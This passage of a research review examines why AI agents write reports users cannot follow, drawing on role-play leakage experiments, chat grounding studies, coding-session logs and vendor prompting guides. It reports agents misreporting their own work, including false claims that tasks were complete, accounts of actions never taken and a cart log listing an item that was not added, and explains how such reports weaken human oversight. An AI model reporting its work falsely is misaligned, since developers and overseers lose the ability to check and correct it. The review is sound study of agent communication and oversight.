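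Newer results are somewhat better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on the medical licensing exam and 0.49 on an exam for physician assistants. The best system in a 2024 competition scored 0.25 on the same licensing exam questions. A perfect correlation is probably out of reach, because the people who write these exams deliberately remove superficial signs of difficulty. Open models ranked the questions more accurately when they compared two at a time than when they rated each one separately, so a single rating doesn't show everything a model can tell about difficulty.

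The exam results are most relevant to jargon. An agent that writes "CUPED adjustment" without explaining it has misjudged what people in the field can be expected to know, and models still judge this imprecisely. But most information gaps concern what the user has seen, which an agent can check. For example, it can find out whether the user has seen the list containing H2 by reading the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Poor estimates of other people's knowledge could therefore reasonably explain some undefined terms, but they are a weak explanation for coined labels and references to material the user hasn't seen.

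### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Gu and colleagues asked two more questions about each story. One was whether Mary will pay for the chips or report the mold next. For the other, they told the model that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Both answers follow from the fact that Mary doesn't know about the mold, but models often got them wrong even when they had that fact right.

| Model | Does the person know? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
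|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on each question. A score of 10 or 15 percent can't come from guessing, so these models were consistently judging people as if those people had known the hidden fact.

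Thinking step by step helped some models, but the reasoning could contain the same mistake. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor who sees her carrying the toolbox has no reason to suspect anything. GPT-4o still reasoned that the neighbor, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control.

Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knows helped much more than a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state. With that answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behavior rose from 67 to 97 percent, and its score for judging behavior rose from 25 to 84 percent. GPT-4o improved too, but still judged behavior correctly only 42 percent of the time. The general instruction had little effect, changing the behavior scores of the three models in this test by between −2 and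 +6 points.

The reminder contained nothing the model hadn't worked out for itself. This is good evidence that a model can have the right estimate and not use it, at least for models of that generation. The newest model in the table is more than a year old, and all the questions are multiple choice. An agent writing a report isn't asked what its reader knows, so the estimate is even less likely to come up.

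### Characters that repeat what they could not hear

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested newer models in a setting closer to an agent's, where the model writes freely and its input includes the hidden information. Games often work this way. The software records who is present, what each character can hear and which languages they speak, and passes this record to a model that speaks for one character.

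In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a character nearby who doesn't understand Spanish. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse.

A character could also name a warehouse by luck. To account for this, Zhang wrote each of the 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact, so that the twin of this scene has a different object in a different place. For each reply, let T be 1 if it mentions the object or place from its own version, and 0 otherwise. Let F be 1 if it mentions the object or place from the twin, and 0 otherwise. The measure, called net use, is

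net use = average of (T − F)

over both versions, in percentage points. Suppose a model ignores the hidden speech and just guesses, naming version A's fact with probability a and version B's with probability b. Its net use is a − b in version A and b − a in version B, so the average is zero. If every reply names its own version's fact and none names the twin's, net use is 100.

The first of Zhang's studies tested 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points when the speech was in a language missing from the character's list of languages, and 72 points when it was in English but the scene record marked it as inaudible to the character. When the speech was replaced with noise of the same form, mentions of the hidden fact fell to 0.3 percent of replies. People who labeled a sample of replies almost always agreed with the program that counted the mentions.

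Net use was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what the mechanics said, and 50 points when the companion asked what to do next, though neither question asked for the content.

In separate calls, Zhang gave the models the same scene and asked, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87 percent of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes that the models had read correctly, which suggests that the leaks didn't come from misreading the scene. Some replies even contradicted themselves. One character reported that two people were "talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", then added that it had something to do with the parking lot.

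Misreading was part of the problem. GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood the foreign speech, and two other models often overlooked the mark for inaudible speech. The remaining errors arose during writing.

A second study extended the test to actions that characters couldn't see and private messages they couldn't read. Across 96 new scenes with invented characters, net use was 61 points for hidden actions and 72 for private messages, compared with 75 for unheard speech and 36 for foreign speech. The hidden facts also influenced what characters did. In tests with four of the models, characters chose between two places to search, and changing the hidden fact from one place to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

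Zhang suggests that fiction in the training data may be responsible. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what a character failed to notice, so training on them gives a model practice at continuing a scene with full knowledge of it. To test this, Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, and they leaked information the character didn't have almost as much as when they played the character. The result is consistent with the idea but doesn't establish it, since the study didn't examine training data or the models' internal workings. Agents' lapses would have to come from a different habit, because agents write reports rather than fiction.

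### Stronger models and a change of layout

Five of the six proprietary models did far better, with a net use of 9 points or less under every way of stating the boundary that Zhang tried. About 99 percent of the time, they still passed on speech the character could understand, so their low net use did not come from refusing to talk. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had a net use of 26 points for foreign speech at low reasoning effort. At high effort, its net use fell to 3 points, and it still passed on everything it was allowed to.

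This resembles Horton and Keysar's finding about speakers under time pressure. But more reasoning does not always help. Among seven open-weight models, turning on reasoning made no difference on average for foreign speech. For unheard speech, it lowered net use by 8.5 points, but nearly all of that drop came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more foreign speech with reasoning than without it.

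Good behavior could also depend on prompt details that should not matter. Zhang's two studies organized their prompts differently, and some models that leaked in the first hardly leaked in the second. Zhang then tested features of the first format in the second, one at a time. With unheard speech, changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 when Zhang repeated the test on new scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the character description mattered most, and changing it alone raised net use from 9 to 68 points.

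The last column below shows what happened when the system prompt, character description, layout and question all changed together. In every test in the table, the companion asked what the character had heard or learned.

| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, second format → with all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
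| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |
| Average of the 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64 → 97 |

A model that scores 0 in one layout and 62 in another can evidently stay within what someone has seen, but doesn't do so reliably. The difference also makes the score from any single test hard to trust, including the good scores in the table. Zhang tried few formats on the proprietary models, and the scenes were short, with one hidden fact each. An agent with a hundred tool outputs in its context has much more to track.

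Size alone does not explain why the proprietary models did better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger than the 11 open-weight models and leaked about as much as they did. Among the smaller Qwen3.5 models, net use did rise with size, from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. Something in how developers train the better models may be responsible, but it can't be identified from this study.

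### Telling a model to ignore something, and taking it away

People find it hard to set aside what they know even when they are paid to, as the Chicago students in the earnings experiment showed. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can do it when asked. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of each case gave the person's race and gender, and one left them out. That version shows what the model decides when it actually lacks the information, which can't be tested in a person who has already seen it.

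The researchers measured each answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Including race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85, which changes the odds by a factor of about 47. Telling the model to ignore the information increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing it increased the shift to 9.24. Qwen showed the same pattern. These instructions partly reduced favoritism toward particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information.

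Letting the models consult a fresh copy of themselves worked much better. When the copy had seen only a version without race and gender, both models mostly adopted its answer, and they no longer significantly favored any group. The models were less reliable when they had to write the message to the copy themselves. Sometimes they sent the details of the case but left out the question, apparently assuming that the copy could see the conversation. Agents make the same mistake when they assume that a user has seen what they have seen.

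Both models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. But Zhang's comparison of remedies supports the same conclusion. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, from over 80. It also made characters 9 points less willing to pass on things they were allowed to know.

Zhang also had models list what the character could perceive and understand before answering. This cut net use of the hidden fact by 65 percent on average. When a translator made the speech understandable, use of permitted content fell by only 2 points. The method worked when the list was right. Four models kept the hidden fact out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing in their answers. But GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech, and six models often listed speech as heard when the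 character couldn't hear it.

The most reliable remedy was to remove the hidden content from the model's input. The software already tracked what each character could perceive, so it replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Net use of the hidden content across the 11 models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters reported what they were allowed to know no less readily than before. Deleting the event altogether also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned its visible part only 32 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the event was replaced.

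Filtering worked worse when the model did it than when software did. In a comparison with six models, the model's filtering reduced the use of permitted private messages by 41 points, while the software's reduced it by about 3. One model's filter removed the content of Japanese speech even for a character who understood Japanese.

Unsurprisingly, the leaks stop when the content is removed. The more useful finding is that judging what someone can know and using that judgment when writing are separate tasks. Models that judged correctly and wrote down their answer could often use it. When they didn't write it down, the judgment frequently had no effect on the text they produced.

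### Names within reach and graders who know too much

An agent may also repeat its private vocabulary for a reason that has little to do with anyone's beliefs. Language models build a reply piece by piece from the text in their context, so a name that appears there twenty times, such as "H2", is likely to appear again in place of a description like "the idea that the two clocks disagree".

Jiang and colleagues traced about half of the coined labels to text that the agent had already written, which fits this explanation. But availability can't be the whole explanation. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained a coined label, although it worked on the same projects. In Zhang's experiments, the hidden fact was equally available in both layouts, yet Gemma-4-31B repeated it in only one.

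A cleaner test would remove the names from the context and keep the findings. Jiang and colleagues came close when they had agents write the reply in a new conversation, but that conversation included the full record of the work, so the names were still there. The new conversation by itself made no clear difference. Another version supplied only a list of results and did no better, but the agent had written that list and could have carried its own labels into it. These tests are evidence against the idea that agents only need a fresh start, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if the names were gone.

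The remaining explanation is training. Developers commonly have people or other models grade a model's answers, then train it to produce more of what the graders prefer. A grader who has the whole session open can look up a label such as H2, and a specialist may not notice an unexplained abbreviation. Either grader would then give full marks to a reply that the user couldn't follow, and might even prefer it over one that explains its terms, because it is shorter.

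There is only indirect evidence for this. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of agents' reports relied on annotators or automatic checkers who had seen the agent's work. Benchmarks for agents usually score whether the task got done, so a reply full of private codes doesn't lower the score. If training resembles these evaluations, it has put little pressure on agents to write for someone who was away. But published evaluations don't show how companies train their models. The large differences between models in both role-play and agent replies are consistent with this explanation, but also with many others. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with graders who see the whole session and once with graders who see only what the user sees.

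### Where role-play stops resembling agent work

The model succeeds in the Spanish scene if the character says nothing about the mirror, because a role-player has to withhold that fact. An agent has to report facts and explain them, so saying nothing about the clocks in the login example is a failure.

The remedies therefore don't transfer directly. Hiding everything the user hasn't seen would leave the agent with nothing to report. It needs the private context to explain what a label stands for, and it has to notice which of its words need explaining. A low score in Zhang's test doesn't show that a model can do this.

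DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested in both experiments. It leaked 71 and 78 points in role-play, far more than most proprietary models, but its 50 percent failure rate as an agent was slightly below average. Results from one model can't show how closely the two abilities are related, but they give no reason to treat one ability as a substitute for the other.

The role-playing models were also given a scene record stating which characters could perceive which events, while an agent usually has to infer what its interface displayed. On the other hand, a model may be more likely to use everything it has been given when writing a scene than when writing a work report. To test agents in an equivalent way, one could ask the model in a separate call whether the user had seen an explanation of H2, then compare the answer with its reply to the user. Until someone runs this test, the claim that agents correctly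 estimate what the user has seen and ignore that estimate rests largely on analogy with the role-playing models.

### Whether a model has any common ground to misjudge

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models only appear to have common ground with their users. On this view, common ground consists of stable facts that both parties keep track of, such as who "he" refers to and what each of them knows. Worden holds that models have only patterns of words, learned from conversations between people who did share common ground, and that users assume the rest is there because people instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can converse. If this is right, a model can't misjudge common ground, and the question of why it ignores what someone has seen doesn't arise.

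In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Fenoglio argues that making an assertion means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to. On this view, only the human in a conversation does that, so describing a model's errors in mental terms is a category mistake. Better performance wouldn't change this, because the argument is about a model's position in a social practice, not its abilities.

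Worden's claim about word patterns is partly empirical, and the evidence on beliefs counts against a strong version of it. Steele and colleagues could switch a model between answering for Anna and answering for the real world without copying in a color from another example, which is hard to describe as only a pattern of words. But what they found is a small, temporary record of one belief in a very short text, far from the stable, shared model of a situation that Worden has in mind. Zhang's layout results also give Worden some support, since a stable record of what a character knows shouldn't stop working when the same information is arranged differently.

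Experiments can't refute Fenoglio's argument, but it doesn't undermine them, because their measures don't require the model to believe anything. Net use counts words in replies, and whether a reply has an information gap depends only on its text and the user's view. If meaning depends on what the recipient can do with a message, as Fenoglio argues, then the recipient's side is the right place to look for failures.

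In the earnings experiment, knowing the answer distorted people's estimates of what others would predict. The exam results are quite similar, because the models' estimates are also off, with the more advanced models overrating the students. But in the role-playing results, most models gave the right answer about what the character could perceive, then wrote as if they didn't know it. Those models are more like Horton and Keysar's speakers, who seemed to plan what to say first and check it against the listener's view afterwards, if they had time.

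"Curse of knowledge" therefore fairly describes what the reader experiences, but it covers at least two faults: misjudging what people know, and failing to act on that knowledge while writing. Better estimates of what people know would help with unexplained jargon. They would do little for a label like H2, because even if the agent found out that the user had never seen it, the agent would still have to explain the label or leave it out.

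## Evidence from logged conversations and coding products

The scripted users in Jiang and colleagues' experiment never asked what "R07" meant, but real users can ask such questions, and logs record them. Researchers have studied logs from chatbots and from more than 20,000 coding sessions. None set out to count replies that users couldn't follow, so their figures are only indirect evidence. Anthropic has also described the problem in its guides for developers who build on its models.

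### Checking understanding in chat

The oldest evidence comes from chat. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people, using 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message the supporter, teacher or persuader had written, the researchers gave the model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message.

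In one lesson, a student describes leading the class as being like a president or mayor. The teacher guesses what the student means and checks by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 writes that being the leader of a class is a big responsibility, without checking what the student meant.

GPT-4 then labeled the messages for three things people do to build common ground: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain one of these. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 percent of their messages, compared with 0.6 percent of the model's. In the emotional support conversations, requests for clarification appeared in 3.1 percent of people's messages and none of the model's. The model's messages in the persuasion conversations had none either, but the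 human persuaders hardly made any.

The model and the people also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on when to ask a follow-up question, with an average kappa of about 0.11. For clarification, kappa was practically zero. A prompt meant to fix the problem raised the share of emotional support messages with follow-up questions from 11 to 42 percent, far above the human rate of 28 percent, and the model still often asked them where a person would not have.

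Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training that rewards the answers people prefer, but their results for emotional support are less clear. In that setting, the open model Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions with this training than without it (16 percent against 20) but acknowledged what people said more often (19 percent against 12), and the margins of error overlap.

All of those conversations were originally between two people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied people using chatbots, drawing on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and on logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compared these with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the turns, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well on a small sample of 30 conversations.

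Chatbot users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7 percent of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12 percent of users' opening messages were attempts to deal with a misunderstanding, and after such a message, the chance that the next one was too rose to 30 percent. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 percent.

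The paper's best-known result, that models were a third as likely as humans to ask for or offer clarification, compares chatbots with their own users. The chatbots clarified in 2 percent of turns and their users in 6 percent. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of turns, so the chatbots did no worse than human assistants on this measure. The chatbots' users clarified more because they had more to clear up. The result for follow-up questions is stronger. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Even this comparison is rough because people brought different tasks to the three services.

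The 6 percent figure for users is the most relevant to replies that people can't follow, because it includes questions like "What did you mean by that?" It also includes cases where users clarified their own messages, and it leaves out users who were confused but didn't ask, so it isn't a rate of unclear replies. The other figures mostly concern the opposite problem, where the model doesn't understand the user and fails to notice.

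Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real opening requests. For some, such as a snippet of code with no question attached, the model should ask the user a question before doing anything else. Seven models, the newest being OpenAI's o3-mini, correctly handled 96 percent of the requests that needed no question but only about 2 percent of those that did. These models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

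Agents ask fewer questions partly by design. A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells the model that nobody is watching and that stopping to ask permission will delay the work. Anthropic warns that the instruction can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. That tradeoff is sensible for a job that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

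### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides by far the most evidence on agents. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dated from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,000 sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

The study counts episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer visibly corrected it or pushed back. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed candidate episodes with quotations. In a second pass, it threw out those the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent genuine. GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into the categories below. An episode can belong to more than one category, so the columns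 add up to more than 100 percent.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
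| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Something else | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Misreporting is the only category defined by what the agent told the developer about its work. It covers false claims of success, reports of actions the agent never took, and exaggerated accounts of how much it had done. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was finished and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column.

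Some misdiagnoses also led agents to make false statements to developers. One developer pasted in build errors that named specific files, and the agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project. The files did exist, and the next build produced the same errors.

Communication in this sense played a part in nearly a quarter of the episodes. But all of these reports were false rather than unclear. The login reply that mentions "H2" contains no false statement, so it wouldn't count as misreporting, no matter how much it confused the developer.

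An obscure report probably wouldn't count as anything else either. A developer who replies "what's H2?" is asking a question, not correcting the agent. Few developers instruct an agent to be understandable, so such a report rarely breaks an instruction. The second pass also removed complaints about an agent's style, such as wordiness or terseness, unless the developer had made them.

Long sessions pose a further problem because Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns to fit each session into GPT-5.4's input. The limit fell from 5,000 characters in short sessions to 500 in very long ones. The median reply from Claude Opus 5 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had over 2,600 characters. In the sessions where an agent had built up the most private vocabulary, GPT-5.4 would often have received only a fragment of a reply that long. Rerunning 30 sessions without the cuts produced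 mostly the same episodes (about 82 percent overlap), but that check covered only the kinds of trouble the study was designed to find.

A study can also count a user's confusion under another category. One developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated. The agent said it would add pagination, then built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The developer wrote, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The study reasonably classifies this as the agent misreading what the developer wanted, but the developer had also misunderstood what the agent had built after reading its description of the work.

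The "something else" row amounts to about 55 episodes. GPT-5.4's instructions encouraged it to use this category freely for new patterns, so if developers often complained openly that they couldn't follow a report, some sign of it should have appeared there. The low number is modest evidence that such complaints are rare. We can infer little from it about how often developers can't follow a report, because a confused developer can ask a question, look at the code, or run the program without understanding the report.

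Developers in these sessions were also better placed to understand the assistant than a user who comes back after an hour. Many coding tools show file changes and commands next to the conversation, so developers could often see what an unclear phrase referred to. Everyone in the study had chosen to make their logs public, which suggests they were fairly experienced.

Tang and colleagues report that misreporting grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the rise is not statistically significant within either code editors or the command line, so part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common. Episodes of all kinds also became less frequent per developer message over the period, so agents may not be misreporting their work more often than they used to.

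### Poor summaries in shared work

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) came closer to recording the problem in *Collaborative Gym*. They had 99 people work with an agent in a web application that combined a chat panel with a shared workspace. Participants planned trips, wrote the related-work section of a research paper, or analyzed data. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and both it and the person could send messages at any time.

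People preferred what users and agents produced together to what an agent produced alone for 86 percent of travel plans, 74 percent of data analyses and 66 percent of literature reviews. But when three of the researchers checked all 150 sessions for 26 kinds of failure, they found at least one communication failure in 65 percent of the sessions. This was the most common group of failures, followed by trouble keeping track of the situation, at 40 percent.

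The table breaks communication into its seven kinds. The last column covers 150 further sessions in which a language model played the user.

| Communication failure | Sessions with people | Sessions with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no progress updates or notice of completion | 33% | 27% |
| Acted without confirming or announcing it | 29% | 46% |
| Worked without letting the user know | 23% | 24% |
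| Gave no estimate of how long the work would take | 15% | 13% |
| Gave an inadequate summary of what it had done | 14% | 14% |
| Missed an implicit cue to act | 12% | 5% |
| Didn't ask about an unclear request | 11% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 65% | 80% |

These figures are shares of sessions, but they can be converted to shares of failures. The rates for all 26 kinds of failure add up to about 310 failures for every 100 sessions with people. Communication failures account for 137 of these, or 44 percent, and inadequate summaries for 14, or between 4 and 5 percent.

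In most cases, then, the agent said too little or said it too late. Only the inadequate summaries resemble the replies that Jiang and colleagues studied, and that category is mixed. In the example that Shao and colleagues describe, the summaries were incorrect, and therefore unfaithful. Others may have been incomplete or hard to follow, and the 14 percent can't be divided among these faults.

The figure could easily be too low for unclear summaries. The researchers who judged them could see the whole record of the session, so they might have understood a reference that puzzled the participant. The participants could also see much of the work as it happened, such as the agent's code and results in a shared notebook during data analysis. Depending on the task, between 21 and 32 percent of their actions were direct changes or searches in the workspace instead of messages. When an agent works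 alone for an hour and then replies, its user has much less information to help them understand the reply.

GPT-4o is also far behind current models, and agents in 2024 did much less work between messages, so the 14 percent figure is a poor guide to how common bad summaries are now. It is still evidence that they were already a recognizable problem in real use.

### Anthropic's descriptions of its own models

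Companies see far more sessions than any of these researchers, and their advice to developers gives some idea of what goes wrong. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 covers the behaviors that, in the company's experience, most often need adjusting. One is that the model's writing can become hard to follow in long conversations or in work with many tool calls. The guide lists references to reasoning the user never saw, chains of arrows in place of sentences, too much implementation detail, and overly technical phrasing. Its suggested remedy also mentions labels the model made up earlier.

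This closely matches what Jiang and colleagues found in other models. Anthropic mentions the two most common kinds of gap: references to material the user hasn't seen and labels the assistant made up.

The guide treats fabricated progress reports separately from unreadable ones. Anthropic says that it tested an instruction against fabrication on tasks designed to provoke it, and that the instruction nearly eliminated it. For unreadable reports, Anthropic says only that the suggested instruction helps. It has published more evidence about fabrication, which is the one of the two problems that Tang and colleagues could count.

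The guide to Fable 5.1 has no section on readability like the one for Fable 5. Anthropic describes the newer model as using little unexplained jargon, although its prose is sometimes denser, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. The earlier problem may not have been solved, because several of the remaining problems look like the old one in a different form. Anthropic also says in the guide that prompts written for Fable 5 should still work, so developers who had added the earlier advice would have kept it.

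Users may get a final message that covers only the last step of a long task, which makes sense to someone who has followed the earlier steps. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long work, and that some developers' prompts tell it to save its findings for the end. It also points out that users may never see the updates, because the text of the model's short notes between tool calls is left out by default and the developer's software has to request it. If the model then writes its final message as a continuation of notes the user never saw, the user learns only about the end of the task. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, or whether the unseen notes are the reason that final messages leave out earlier steps.

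Some products hide tool outputs from users. Anthropic warns that unless developers tell Fable 5.1 about this, it may run a command to "show" the user something that the product never displays. This is a direct example of an assistant assuming that its user has seen what it has seen. Unlike the role-playing models, which had the right information and didn't use it, Fable 5.1 lacks the information it needs here, because nothing in its context describes the user's screen.

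The advice on compaction may add to the problem. Anthropic offers an instruction for writing the summary to developers whose software shortens long sessions. It asks the model to keep names and numbers exactly and to stay close to the user's words, while allowing it to reduce its own explanations to their conclusions. This is reasonable if the aim is to continue the work, but it makes a label like "H2" more likely to survive without its definition. The instruction also doesn't explicitly ask for a record of which terms the agent has already explained to the user. Nobody has published a test of whether such summaries lead to more unexplained labels.

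Anthropic's overview of its prompting guides lists the topics of nine of them. It lists final reports only for the guide to Fable 5.2, but it lists progress updates for five of the guides, so keeping users informed has remained a concern across models. According to the overview, Fable 5.2 sometimes gives few updates during long runs of tool calls and may start work without saying what it is about to do.

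Which topics a guide or a list of topics includes depends on what changed since the last model and on what the writers thought developers would need. The overview's entry for Fable 5, for example, doesn't mention readability, even though the Fable 5 guide has a whole section on it. So this history doesn't show that the fault appeared in Fable 5, vanished in 5.1 and returned in 5.2.

If a model's guide doesn't mention this problem, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. Claude Opus 5 is the best example. It had the highest failure rate in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but Anthropic's guide to it doesn't mention references to unseen material or made-up labels. The guide describes a model that writes too much, readily announcing what it is about to do and often correcting its own earlier statements. Developers who followed the guide would ask for shorter replies, which can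 still be full of unexplained labels.

Anthropic has also shortened the system prompt, or standing instructions, that its coding agent Claude Code receives at the start of each session. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company reports that it removed more than 80 percent of this prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Older copies of the prompt are therefore a poor guide to what these models are now told about their readers. The evaluations may not show whether the cut affected readability, since an agent can normally pass a coding test by writing code that works, even if nobody understands its final message.

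### How much weight the guides can bear

The guides are good evidence that the fault occurs in real products, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in a model it is selling. Anthropic must have seen this one repeatedly to describe it in such detail, including the arrows. Anthropic also claims to cover the behaviors that most often need adjusting, which suggests that the fault wasn't rare in Fable 5.

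But Anthropic doesn't say in the guides how often this happens. "Can produce" would be true whether it happened in one session out of three or one in 300. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it looked at, who judged them or what counted as hard to follow. The advice is about Anthropic's own models, so it can't show whether other companies' agents are better or worse. Jiang and colleagues' finding that all seven model families had the problem to some degree is much stronger evidence on that point.

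The 54 percent from their scripted test therefore has no comparable figure from real use. Tang and colleagues' figure of 0.3 percent for "something else" doesn't contradict it, because the 0.3 percent is a share of the episodes in which developers pushed back, while the 54 percent is a share of all replies. Both figures could be right if most people who can't follow a reply never object to it.

Researchers could use coding logs to test whether developers are more likely to ask a question or repeat a request after an agent's reply contains unexplained expressions. The logs contain the developer's messages, the agent's replies and many of the tool calls, which is most of what a reader model needs to flag such expressions. Researchers would have to keep the replies whole and count questions as well as complaints. The hardest part would be working out what each developer had seen on screen, which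 the logs don't record.

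## Checking an agent's work from its own report

A developer who doesn't know what "H2" means can't tell whether the agent was right about it. This weakens oversight, a person's ability to notice and correct an agent's errors.

### Where a check breaks down

A supervisor has to do four things to check a claim properly, and the reply in the login example makes each of them harder.

1. Understand the claim. "It was H2" gives the developer nothing to agree or disagree with. Someone who knew that H2 was a mismatch between two clocks could at least ask whether that would make a login session expire.
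2. Find the evidence. "H1 and H3 are out" depends on checks of the password and the database. The reply mentions neither check, so the developer doesn't know which output to ask for.
3. Compare the evidence with the claim. The developer can rerun the login test and watch it pass, but this doesn't show that the agent found the right cause. To test the explanation, they would have to know that it involved clocks.
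4. Decide what to do. "The nightly job shifts too, as noted above" gives the developer no reason to warn the people who read the sales report.

Asking the agent would usually clear all this up. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked copies of coding agents about the work at four points in each of 37 tasks, and the copies answered 94 percent of the questions correctly. But a supervisor has to know that there is something to ask about. A supervisor who sees an undefined label can tell that information is missing, but may not notice when the report leaves out a consequence.

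Supervisors also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes some who treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Such a developer would see the login test pass, stop checking, and never find out about the sales report.

### Clear reports can be false

A reply can be usable without being faithful, and vice versa. The replies below all follow the same work on the login test.

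| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | "The login test passes again. I corrected the server's time zone, which also moves the times on the nightly sales report by an hour." | "The login test passes again. I corrected the server's time zone, which affects nothing else." |
| Unusable | "Fixed, it was H2. The nightly job shifts too, as noted above." | "Fixed, it was H2. The nightly job stays the same, as noted above." |

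With the faithful but unusable reply, the developer has to ask a question or spend some time looking through files. The usable but unfaithful reply may do more harm, because the developer understands every word and has no reason to ask anything. They discover the error when somebody misreads the sales report.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this. A participant ordering pizza through an agent added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

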